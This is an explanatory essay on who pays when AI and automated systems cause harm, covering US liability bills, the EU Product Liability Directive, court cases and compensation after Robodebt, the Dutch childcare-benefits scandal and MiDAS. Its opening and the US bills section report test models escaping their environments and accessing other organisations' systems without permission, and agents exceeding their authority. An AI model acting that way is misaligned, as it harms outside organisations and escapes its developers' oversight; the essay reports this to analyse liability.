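In 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got out of their test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Nobody had told the models to do this, according to *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026). Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident involving Hugging Face.

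Here the developer was also running the agents, so it is easy to identify as the company that might have to pay, but it is less clear whether it owes anything. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that few precedents establish who pays for damage by rogue agents or how careful developers have to be.

The five rules would treat the developer differently:

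| Rule | Would the developer pay the other organisation? |
|---|---|
| Negligence | Only if its testing or containment was careless |
| Strict liability | Yes, for losses the rule covers |
| Liability as if for an employee | Probably, if the same act by a human employee would have been a legal wrong |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer would pay if the developer was liable under one of the other rules |
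| Legal personality | The agent would owe the money, but might have none |

Under negligence, liability depends partly on when the harm happened. The first developer whose agents escaped from its test environment could argue that nobody expected it. After the incidents of 2026, a developer whose test environment had the same weakness would find that much harder to argue.

The other organisation may also struggle to obtain compensation because its main costs may be investigating the incident and closing its service for a few days, and negligence law often does not compensate strangers for purely financial losses. Criminal law may not help either, because the main US computer-crime statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and a developer can say that it never intended its agents to leave the test. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents.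 Current Law Falls Short*, argues that the law needs to change before it can make AI companies answer for such conduct.

Liability is harder to assign after a developer releases an agent, because one company may have built the model, a second may host it, a third may have adapted it, and a user may have given it the task. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but companies hosting or deploying a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

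This is reasonable for a model that the developer runs on its own computers, where it can monitor use and correct faults. It is less convincing for a model that anyone can download. The developer cannot monitor or recall a business's copy, so the business that deploys it should usually bear more of the liability. The developer should still be liable for harm from dangers that it could have removed before release.

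In either case, the injured stranger should not have to work out each company's share of the liability. It would be simpler to let them claim the full amount from either the deployer or the developer, and let the two companies divide the cost afterwards. Colorado divides fault proportionally in discrimination cases, which can leave a victim without full compensation if one company is bankrupt. However, if each company is liable for the full amount, a small deployer might have to pay for a fault in a model it could not inspect, which is another reason for compulsory insurance.

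### Proposals in the United States

Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks have argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, President Trump's AI task force warned companies to report incidents immediately and repair any harm, but it did not specify the penalty. Relying on existing law also means that courts must decide what that law leaves unsettled, one case at a time.

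Members of Congress have proposed several changes, none of which is law:

| Proposal | Sponsors and date | Effect on liability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Lummis, June 2025 | Protects developers that meet disclosure conditions | Introduced |
| AI LEAD Act | Durbin and Hawley, September 2025 | Applies product liability to AI systems | Introduced |
| Trump America AI Act | Blackburn, March 2026 | Allows negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers | Discussion draft |
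| AI AGENT Act | Warner, July 2026 | Creates duties for agents, but does not allocate losses | Introduced and sent to a Senate committee |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Hawley and Murphy, October 2026 | Makes agents' developers and operators liable for hacking | Introduced |
| CLAIM Act | Trahan, October 2026 | Makes it easier for third parties to sue developers | Discussion draft |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer, November 2026 | Makes developers liable for models' unintended acts against third parties | Discussion draft |

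The AI LEAD Act is the most developed of the general liability bills. It would let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General sue developers over defective designs or missing warnings, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compared AI with a toy car, arguing that parents can sue the maker if a defective toy injures their child.

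The National Law Review explains that a deployer could be liable under the AI LEAD Act if it misused the system or changed it without authorisation, but could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent. Victims could therefore still seek compensation from such a deployer if the developer was bankrupt. The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law, which would help existing victims but could not make past designs safer. Developers would reasonably object that they had no chance to adapt. By March 2026 the bill had four cosponsors from both parties, but PolicyRisk recorded no roll-call vote on it.

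Senator Blackburn's draft would protect some victims better than Colorado's Act does. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains that the draft would make a developer and a deployer jointly and severally liable if both contributed to the harm, which the Act does not do. The draft would cover financial and reputational harm as well as physical injury, which would help an organisation whose main loss was the cost of responding to a break-in.

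Senator Lummis's RISE Act, by contrast, would shield developers from liability if they publish information about how they trained and specified their models (VentureBeat, 2025). *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), gives the argument for this kind of bargain, which is that companies may be more open about their practices if they do not fear lawsuits. The public might then learn about dangers earlier. But a person the system had already injured would lose a legal claim and get only published information in return, so a shield should at least come with a compensation fund.

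The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), which Senator Warner introduced on 21 July 2026 and which went to the Senate Commerce Committee, is mainly about competition. It would require large online platforms to admit agents that users have authorised, and would require the agents to follow instructions, protect data and act with reasonable care. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill would not settle who pays when an agent exceeds its authority. For example, if a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books a far more expensive one than expected, the bill would not determine whether the user, hotel, platform or agent's provider bears the cost.

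The break-ins led to bills aimed at agents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Senators Hawley and Murphy proposed civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents. Criminal liability could deter executives who treat damages as a business cost. But unless prosecutors had to prove recklessness or intent, the bill could also punish people for acts they could not reasonably have prevented, the injustice Matthias described.

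Representative Trahan released a discussion draft of the CLAIM Act a week later. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes it as making it easier for third parties to sue developers.

The SAFE AI Act combines liability with safety regulation. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors promise safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Civil penalties normally go to the government, so the liability provisions matter more to victims. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the discussion draft would hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. The 2026 break-ins fit that description almost exactly. But most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months.

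The SAFE AI Act would let states keep stronger protections. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes another Senate draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies but override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, that draft might remove California's ban on blaming the AI.

The current Congress ends in early January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their proposals.

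## How an injured person proves a claim

Whichever liability rule applies, an injured person usually has to prove that they suffered a kind of harm the law compensates, that a product was defective or somebody breached a duty, and that the defect or breach caused the harm. An AI system can make all three harder to prove.

Harm is easy to show when someone breaks an arm, but a job applicant rejected by software can rarely show that she would otherwise have got the job.

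To prove a defect, an injured person needs evidence that the system was less safe than people were entitled to expect. A mistake alone does not prove this. If the autonomous eye test wrongly clears a patient, the company can reply that some misses were to be expected from its published trial. The patient would need to show more, for example that the test often failed on eyes like hers.

Causation is often the hardest of the three to prove. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, attribute this to four features of some AI systems. The systems learn statistical patterns instead of causes, so one that recognises objects in daylight may fail under new lighting. They are opaque, and their behaviour in unfamiliar situations is unpredictable. Some also keep learning, so the system an expert examines may differ from the one that caused the accident.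 The researchers found that an expert could still struggle to establish the cause even in the best case for victims, in which the defendant hands over its documents, training data and logs. They concluded that the law should make the victim's task easier. The European Commission, which employs them, proposed rules to do so in the same year.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Those rules became the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. It covers products that businesses first supply or put into service after 8 December 2026. As in other product liability law, the victim must prove that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless.

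Software now counts as a product under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Its recitals (explanatory notes) add that this includes software running in the cloud, and that AI developers count as manufacturers. Free, open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects.

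Suppose that in March 2027 a woman in Germany buys a newly made home robot that carries laundry and orders groceries. The manufacturer is in South Korea, and another firm supplied the vision software. In September the manufacturer installs an update over the internet. Two days later the robot drives into her in the hallway, breaking her wrist and her tablet. The directive covers only some of her losses:

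| Loss | Amount | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical costs and lost earnings | €14,000 | Yes |
| Pain and suffering | €8,000 | Yes, because German law compensates for it |
| The tablet, which she used for work and leisure | €600 | Yes |
| Recovering family photos from the tablet | €300 | Yes |
| Recovering work files from the tablet | €500 | No |
| The robot itself | €4,000 | No, though she may have a contract claim against the shop |
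| Groceries that the robot ordered by mistake | €200 | No, this is a purely financial loss |

She can therefore claim €22,900. The old directive excluded the first €500 of property damage, but the new one has no such threshold.

She can sue the Korean manufacturer, but it may be easier to sue the company that imported the robot or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, she can sue a company that stored and shipped the robot. The shop is liable only if she cannot identify any of these companies and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her asking. The vision software firm is also liable if a defect in its component made the robot defective. Each liable company may have to pay the full amount, and none can use a contract to limit what it owes her.

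### The update

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. It cannot use this defence if the defect came from software under its control, including an update. It may also be liable if it failed to supply an update needed for safety. But if the woman had carelessly ignored an update that would have prevented the accident, a court could reduce her compensation.

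Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to learn and develop unexpected behaviour should also remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. That would cover the galloping robot dog in Matthias's example. The manufacturer might still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so the company's own ignorance is no excuse. Finland's draft law excludes this defence altogether.

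If the woman had bought her robot in 2025, the old directive would probably apply, even to an accident in 2027. An update brings an older product under the new rules only if it changes the product substantially. The old rules will therefore cover many people's robots and cars for years.

### Disclosure and presumptions

The woman does not know what the update changed. Once she has sued and presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can require the manufacturer to explain technical material clearly, and can limit who sees trade secrets. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* points out that the directive does not define "plausibility", so courts in different countries may set different thresholds.

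Countries also differ over what a defendant must produce. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, Denmark's draft law lets courts order a company to compile new documents from information it already has, whereas Finland's covers only how the company presents existing evidence. The difference could matter a great deal if a robot that records millions of sensor readings injures someone, because the raw data would be almost useless to that person.

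The court must presume some facts in her favour unless the manufacturer disproves them:

| What the court presumes | What triggers the presumption |
|---|---|
| The robot was defective | The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as required |
| The robot was defective | It breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm |
| The robot was defective | An obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary or foreseeable use |
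| The defect caused the harm | The robot was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of harm |
| A defect, causation or both | Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and she shows that what she cannot prove is likely |

The second trigger includes a product that lacks the logging the law requires, so a manufacturer cannot benefit from having kept no records.

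If hallway camera footage shows the robot hitting her while she stood still in good light, a court could reasonably find an obvious malfunction. It would then presume a defect, and probably causation too, since being knocked over often breaks a wrist. Without the footage, the manufacturer could argue that she stepped backwards into the robot's path.

She would then rely on the last presumption. She might show that the robot had worked for six months without a collision, and that other owners reported collisions after the same update. She would not have to explain how the robot's AI works. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the update made the robot defective. Without the presumption, she would lose in many European courts, because they normally require a much higher probability. Under the presumption, 60% may be enough, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

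Under the presumptions, the claimant still needs evidence that a defect is likely. Jones Day, which advises businesses, therefore overstates the change when it warns that manufacturers may have to prove their products safe before anyone has proved a defect. So does Sweden, which according to Jones Day regards the presumptions as a de facto reversal of the burden of proof. The manufacturer also has the logs, the earlier software version and the engineers who wrote the update, so it can investigate the accident much more cheaply than the claimant can. But the presumptions will sometimes make a company pay for an accident its product did not cause, and insurers already consider this when they set premiums.

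### National laws

Each EU country must put the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. Germany has since passed its law, published on 27 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). On 4 December, Austria still had only a ministry draft.

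If a country is late in passing a law to implement the new directive, victims can suffer, because a directive binds governments and people generally cannot enforce it directly against a company. Until the law passes, they may have to rely on the old rules, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as their wording allows.

The national laws are supposed to give victims the same protection, but they already differ. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at Reed Smith, note that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test of how difficult proof must be. Victims may win more easily there, at least until the CJEU decides whether the change is allowed.

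### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not by itself compensate for purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. A person whose benefit payments stop, or who is unfairly rejected by recruitment software, must claim under other laws. Companies cannot claim for their own losses under the directive, so it would not help an organisation if an escaped AI agent entered its systems.

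In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims with claims under national law that somebody was at fault. Courts could have ordered developers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, even before the victim sued. If the victim proved a relevant breach of duty and showed that the AI's output had caused the harm, the court could have presumed that the breach led to that output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

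Even after the proposal's withdrawal, a rejected job applicant has some help proving a claim, because EU discrimination law makes an employer disprove discrimination once the applicant has established facts that suggest it. The proposal would have made those facts easier to obtain. Someone who lost money because of a careless automated decision has no similar help with the burden of proof, and in some countries cannot recover purely financial losses from a party with whom they have no contract.

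### Three North American cases

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a customer won compensation for a financial loss without any technical evidence. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount later. Another page on the site stated the opposite. Air Canada refused the discount and argued before a British Columbia tribunal that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave.

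The tribunal rejected this in February 2024, holding that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that someone reasonably relies on. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, so he did not have to explain how the chatbot worked. The tribunal awarded him C$812.02, including interest and fees, and Air Canada said it would comply. The decision does not bind other courts.

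*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a software company can be liable for discrimination in its customers' hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and received only rejections. One arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. US employment discrimination laws cover employers and their agents. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated part of the hiring decision to its software.

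In May 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claim go ahead as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over, and in July she extended it to people screened by another Workday product, HiredScore. Neither ruling decided whether anyone suffered discrimination, and Workday denies that its software makes hiring decisions. Mobley can win the age claim without showing that Workday meant to discriminate, but he will need data on how its software treated older applicants.

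In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided fault between a driver and a manufacturer. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance on. As he reached for a phone he had dropped, the car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The claimants argued that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator.

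In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total compensation | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% share | about $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Total that Tesla owes | about $243 million |

In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said after the trial that it would appeal, and an appeal court could reduce or cancel the award.

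Under the new EU directive, a third party's fault does not reduce what a manufacturer owes a victim. If a European court found a car defective in a similar case, the manufacturer would owe the victims full compensation, but could try to recover part of that money from the driver. The manufacturer would probably not owe punitive damages, which most European countries do not award in such cases.

### The presumption that computers work

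Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not, which is almost the opposite of the new EU directive's starting point. The Post Office scandal shows the danger of this presumption. Between 1999 and 2015, courts across the UK convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices, many of them for theft or false accounting. The evidence came from Horizon, accounting software made by Fujitsu that did not use AI. The shortfalls it showed in branch accounts were often caused by errors in the software.

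Seema Misra went to prison in 2010, while pregnant, over a supposed shortfall of about £74,000. She maintained that Horizon was unreliable, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that might have proved it. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

Before 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records. Parliament repealed this requirement, partly because it was difficult to meet for complicated systems. Courts now presume that the computer was working properly, which is sensible for a cash machine's clock but unfair when the person challenging the computer cannot see its error reports. This presumption contributed to the Horizon convictions, but so did the Post Office's failure to disclose what it knew about the system's faults. A different presumption would not have helped much if the Post Office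 had continued to hide them.

In May 2024 Parliament passed a statute quashing most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, but it left the presumption in place. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on how criminal courts should treat evidence produced by software. The ministry suggested leaving routine material, such as text messages and photographs, out of any reform. The call itself did not change the law, and a reform limited to criminal courts would not help someone suing for compensation.

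A better rule would require anyone who relies on a computer's output to first disclose the computer's known faults, recent changes and error reports. Disclosure is especially important for AI systems, which can be wrong even when every component is working as designed. The rule would add work to simple cases, so courts could require disclosure only when the other side gives a specific reason to doubt the output.

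### Evidence to preserve

An injured person should start collecting evidence immediately, because the company may update the system or delete its logs.

| Evidence | What it can show | How to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and sensor data | What the system detected and did | Ask the developer and deployer in writing to preserve them |
| Software and model version | Whether an update changed its behaviour | Photograph the version number and do not install updates or reset the device |
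| Instructions, prompts and settings | What the user asked for and which actions the system was allowed to take | Save the conversation, settings and manual |
| Warnings and advertising | What the company told people to expect | Save dated copies of web pages and screen messages |
| The supervisor's record | What the supervisor saw, how long they had and whether they could intervene | Ask the deployer for the review record, staff rota and training material |

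The woman with the robot should switch it off and disconnect it from the internet, so that an update cannot replace the software version she wants an expert to examine. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, so if she requests them a year later, they may already have been deleted.

After the Benavides crash, the car sent a record of the collision to Tesla within minutes and deleted its own copy. Tesla said for years that it could not find the record, until an expert working for the claimants recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied deliberately hiding the record. Few claimants could afford that kind of investigation.

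The supervisor's record can help either side. If it shows that a benefits official spent ten seconds on a file, it is evidence against the agency. It may also protect the official from blame if it shows that the agency assigned them 400 files that day.

### Which claims are worth bringing

Many people with a good case will never sue because it would cost too much. Suppose a lawyer and a technical expert would cost the woman with the robot €20,000. In most of Europe the loser also pays much of the winner's costs, so suppose she recovers her costs if she wins and owes the manufacturer another €15,000 if she loses.

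She has a 60% chance of winning, so her expected gain is 60% of €22,900, or €13,740, and her expected loss is 40% of €35,000, or €14,000. The claim is not quite worth bringing, even though she will probably win. If the presumptions raise her chance of winning to 75%, her expected gain rises to €17,175 and her expected loss falls to €8,750, so suing becomes worthwhile.

Even then, claims for less than about €11,700 would lose money on average, including most claims over deleted photos, wrong advice from a chatbot and benefits that stop for a few weeks. In the United States, where each side normally pays its own costs, the woman would expect to win €17,175 and spend €20,000, so few lawyers would take her case for a share of the award.

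Legal expenses insurance and cheap tribunals like the one Moffatt used can make smaller claims possible. Such tribunals work best when a screenshot is enough to settle the dispute. If the loss is small, a claim that needs an expert to examine a neural network will usually cost more than the loss itself.

A collective action spreads the cost of suing across many claimants. Suppose the update also deleted photos belonging to 10,000 owners, who lost €300 each. None of them could sensibly sue alone, but their combined claim is worth €3 million. Assume the case costs the owners €400,000 and the manufacturer €300,000, the loser pays both sides' costs, and the owners have a 75% chance of winning. Their expected gain after costs is then about €2.1 million, or just over €200 per owner.

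Much of the money from a collective action can go to the lawyers and the investors who fund the case. In 2019 the Post Office settled with 555 claimants for £57.75 million, but about £46 million of that went to legal costs and funding, leaving the claimants an average of little more than £20,000 each. The case also exposed faults in the Post Office's Horizon software and helped many people overturn their convictions.

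People may also have to join a collective action before they can benefit. Workday told the court that its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, so hundreds of millions of people might be eligible. US law requires each person to opt in to the age discrimination claim. In the EU, approved consumer organisations can sue businesses for compensation on behalf of consumers, and each country decides whether people must opt in. These actions would help the robot owners, but generally not job applicants or people whose benefits a public agency had wrongly stopped.

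## How to compensate people after large-scale automated errors

Faulty software at a public agency can harm hundreds of thousands of people in the same way, and few of them will appeal or sue. Australia's Robodebt programme demanded repayment of welfare debts that people did not owe. The Dutch tax authority wrongly made parents repay childcare benefits. Michigan falsely accused unemployed people of fraud using a system called MiDAS. Robodebt and MiDAS used fixed rules, while the Dutch authority used machine learning but its officials still made the decisions.

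| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of software | Fixed rules | A machine-learning risk model | Fixed rules |
| What it did | Compared income records and calculated debts | Scored applications so that officials could choose which to check | Compared income records and decided whether people had committed fraud |
| Autonomy | High from September 2016 | Low | High in most fraud cases until August 2015 |
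| Main error | Spreading a year's income evenly over fortnights | Demanding a whole year's benefit back over small mistakes | Spreading a quarter's income evenly over weeks, and treating silence as fraud |
| People affected | About 433,000 | More than 40,000 parents recognised by 2025 | About 40,000 |

### How Robodebt created debts

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office assesses income by the year. The Robodebt scheme averaged the annual figure over the fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported. If the averaged figure was higher, the person appeared to have been overpaid.

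Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight. A recipient can earn A$150 a fortnight before the benefit is reduced, and it then falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar earned. A student works for half the year, earning A$1,000 a fortnight and claiming nothing. For the other half she has no work, truthfully reports no income and receives the benefit. Her earnings for the year total A$13,000, which averages A$500 over 26 fortnights.

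| For the 13 fortnights on the benefit | Real income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$325 |
| Benefit she received | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparent overpayment per fortnight | A$0 | A$175 |
| Total debt | A$0 | A$2,275 |

Averaging gives the right answer only for people who earn about the same every fortnight. An expert witness to the later public inquiry explained in an Austaxpolicy article that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have such steady earnings. Students are especially likely to have uneven earnings because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

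According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, staff had previously investigated about 20,000 of the riskiest mismatches a year by hand and used averaging only as a last resort (Manthorpe, 2021, *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program*). From 2015 the agency reviewed every mismatch since 2010–11 and required the person to explain it. If she did not reply, or had lost some payslips, the agency filled the gaps with averaged income.

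Staff handled about 100,000 cases by hand in the first year, before the agency began full automation in September 2016. They used the same method as the automated system, so having people involved did not prevent the error.

### Warnings and repayment in Australia

Government lawyers warned in late 2014, before Robodebt began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. These findings come from the Royal Commission, the public inquiry that reported in 2023, and are quoted by Justice Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

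Later warnings did not stop the programme either. A tribunal repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017) records that an Ombudsman's report criticised the system's planning and testing in April 2017. The Royal Commission found that deception involving the Department of Social Services lay behind an Ombudsman's report on the scheme, and that the responsible minister had used the media to discourage criticism. It concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed Robodebt at the beginning of 2017, but the programme ran until November 2019.

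On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone. Eight days later it consented to a court order that averaging could not establish one woman's debt. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2021) put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, of which the government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 people. The agency eventually found that about 70% of the programme's debts relied on averaging, so Chesterman's 2019 figure of about one in five debt notices being wrong was far too low.

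The victims' money is arriving in four stages:

| When | What | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly July–November 2020 | Refunds | People who had repaid averaged debts |
| September 2022 | About A$112 million in total, calculated much like interest | Broadly the same people |
| October 2026–March 2027 (expected) | A flat A$1,750 or A$1,000 | People who registered and chose a flat payment |
| From mid-2028 (expected) | An individually assessed sum | People who registered and chose an assessment |

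Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* explains the 2022 payments, which came from a class action settled in 2020. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the victims' lawyers had not seen. These supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility. The government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, without admitting liability, and the court approved the agreement in June 2026.

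SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the programme cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. That figure probably includes uncollected debts that the government cancelled. Ministers had expected the wider package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

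The Dutch tax authority paid parents part of their childcare costs in advance and checked later whether they were entitled to the money. From 2013, a self-learning model scored applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores without being told the reasons for them. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that using citizenship this way was unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million, none of which went to parents.

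The model affected whom officials investigated, but an all-or-nothing rule produced the large debts. Suppose childcare cost €12,000, the benefit was €10,000 and the parent had to pay the other €2,000. If she had proof of paying only €1,800 of her share, officials could demand the whole €10,000 back. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. Officials also stopped payments to hundreds of families at once, without needing the model to select them, because they suspected a childcare agency of fraud. Removing the model would have made the selection fairer but left the all-or-nothing rule in place.

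In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in a memo that the authority had wronged parents in one such investigation and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow the advice. The National Ombudsman criticised the same investigation that August. After journalists and members of parliament pursued the matter, a parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice". The government resigned a month later. Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensation in December 2024.

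The government promised every recognised victim at least €30,000, whatever the size of the original debt. Parents who had lost more could apply for a full assessment and then for compensation for their actual losses. By 2025, nearly 70,000 parents had applied and the authority had recognised more than 40,000. It had completed almost all initial checks, but many parents with larger losses were still waiting for a final decision more than four years after the promise.

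### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS in October 2013. The system compared claimants' reports with employers' records and, like Robodebt, could spread income evenly over weeks when a person had not worked. It then sent a questionnaire asking whether the claimant had intentionally given false information. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked. If a claimant didn't reply in time, MiDAS could find her guilty of fraud. The state could then demand the benefit back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and take the money from her wages or tax refund.

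Judges who heard individual appeals overturned many of the findings, but the agency kept using the system. It stopped fully automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, a few months after claimants and a trade union had sued in federal court. Its own later review shows how bad the decisions had been:

| How the agency decided | Cases reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
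| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The lower error rate suggests that human involvement helped, although the cases may also have been different. The rate is still close to 50%, as one would expect if some staff approved findings without checking them.

The agency had refunded about $21 million by 2017. Compensation took much longer, because Michigan argued that people could not sue it for damages. In July 2022 the state's highest court ruled that they could, if the state had taken their property without a fair process. The parties settled that autumn for $20 million, which only a little over 3,000 people shared. A court gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the case began.

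### Comparing the ways of paying

| Method | Speed | Accuracy | Who misses out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic refund | Months, once the agency has found the cases | Exact for money taken, but ignores other harm | People whose records do not show the error, and people who never paid but suffered in other ways |
| Flat payment | Months, if it needs no proof | Too much for some people and too little for others | People whose losses exceed it, if they cannot claim more |
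| Individual assessment | Years | Best for large and unusual losses | People without evidence, or too ill or tired to apply |
| Class settlement | Years to negotiate, then as fast as the methods it uses | Depends on those methods and on the total sum | People outside the class and, if it requires registration, people who do not register |

A class settlement sets the total, but somebody still has to divide it using one or more of the other methods. The 2026 Robodebt settlement combines flat payments with individual assessment. People who paid money towards an unlawful debt can take A$1,750 without proving anything, if any corrected debt was smaller than what they paid. Other people with averaged debts can take A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them some loss.

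Anyone in these groups can instead ask to have their losses assessed. The scheme caps compensation for psychiatric illness at A$50,000 and for distress connected to other losses at A$20,000. Bereaved people can also claim if a debt contributed to a death and the death made them ill.

Assessing every claim individually would cost too much. The administrator expected the scheme to cost about A$57 million to run, or about A$455 for each of the roughly 125,000 people who registered, even though many of them will take the flat payment of A$1,750. Assessing the claim of someone who lost a few hours on the telephone could cost more than the loss itself, but the flat payment is far too little for someone who became seriously ill.

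The scheme makes people choose between the two, so those with the worst losses have to give up the quick payment and wait until at least 2028. The Dutch scheme is better for parents because it pays the flat sum first and lets them claim more afterwards. But its promise of €30,000 attracted many applicants who did not qualify, and officials had to check every one. A first payment of a few thousand euros would have needed less checking, leaving more staff for the families with the largest losses.

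The requirement to register excluded far more people than the eligibility rules did. Only 34.4% of the class registered for the new Robodebt settlement. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned people that the settlement would bind them even if they did nothing. Those who did nothing therefore receive no money and lose the right to sue. Any money left over goes back to the government.

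One objector pointed out that vulnerable people were the least likely to realise that they had to register, since the 2021 settlement had not required it. Beach accepted that some may have stayed away because they find it hard to deal with officials, but held that the new scheme's complexity justified registration. That is reasonable for people who need an assessment, but less convincing for those entitled to A$1,750 without proof, because the government had already put them into categories and paid most of them in 2022.

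The settlement also gives nothing to people who supplied their own income figures after receiving a notice, if the resulting debt did not rely on averaging. Their debts may have been correct, but they endured the same demands.

Legal costs and funding take a much smaller share in the Robodebt case than in the Post Office case. The company that financed the Robodebt appeal asked for A$71.25 million of the A$475 million compensation fund, and the court allowed A$35 million. That leaves an average of about A$3,500 for each registered person. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that the company has since appealed the amount. The government is paying the legal and administrative costs separately.

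### A procedure for repair

An agency that discovers such an error should first suspend collection of every debt the error might have affected. After Australia's announcement of November 2019, staff instead froze each debt only when they had confirmed that it relied on averaging, and the agency kept collecting the rest. It argued that its computers could not freeze one type of debt without freezing others, and that restarting valid debts would confuse people. Manthorpe answered that temporarily pausing a valid debt does much less harm than collecting an unlawful one. For every ten debts in the programme, a general pause would have protected people from about seven unlawful ones and delayed three others by some months.

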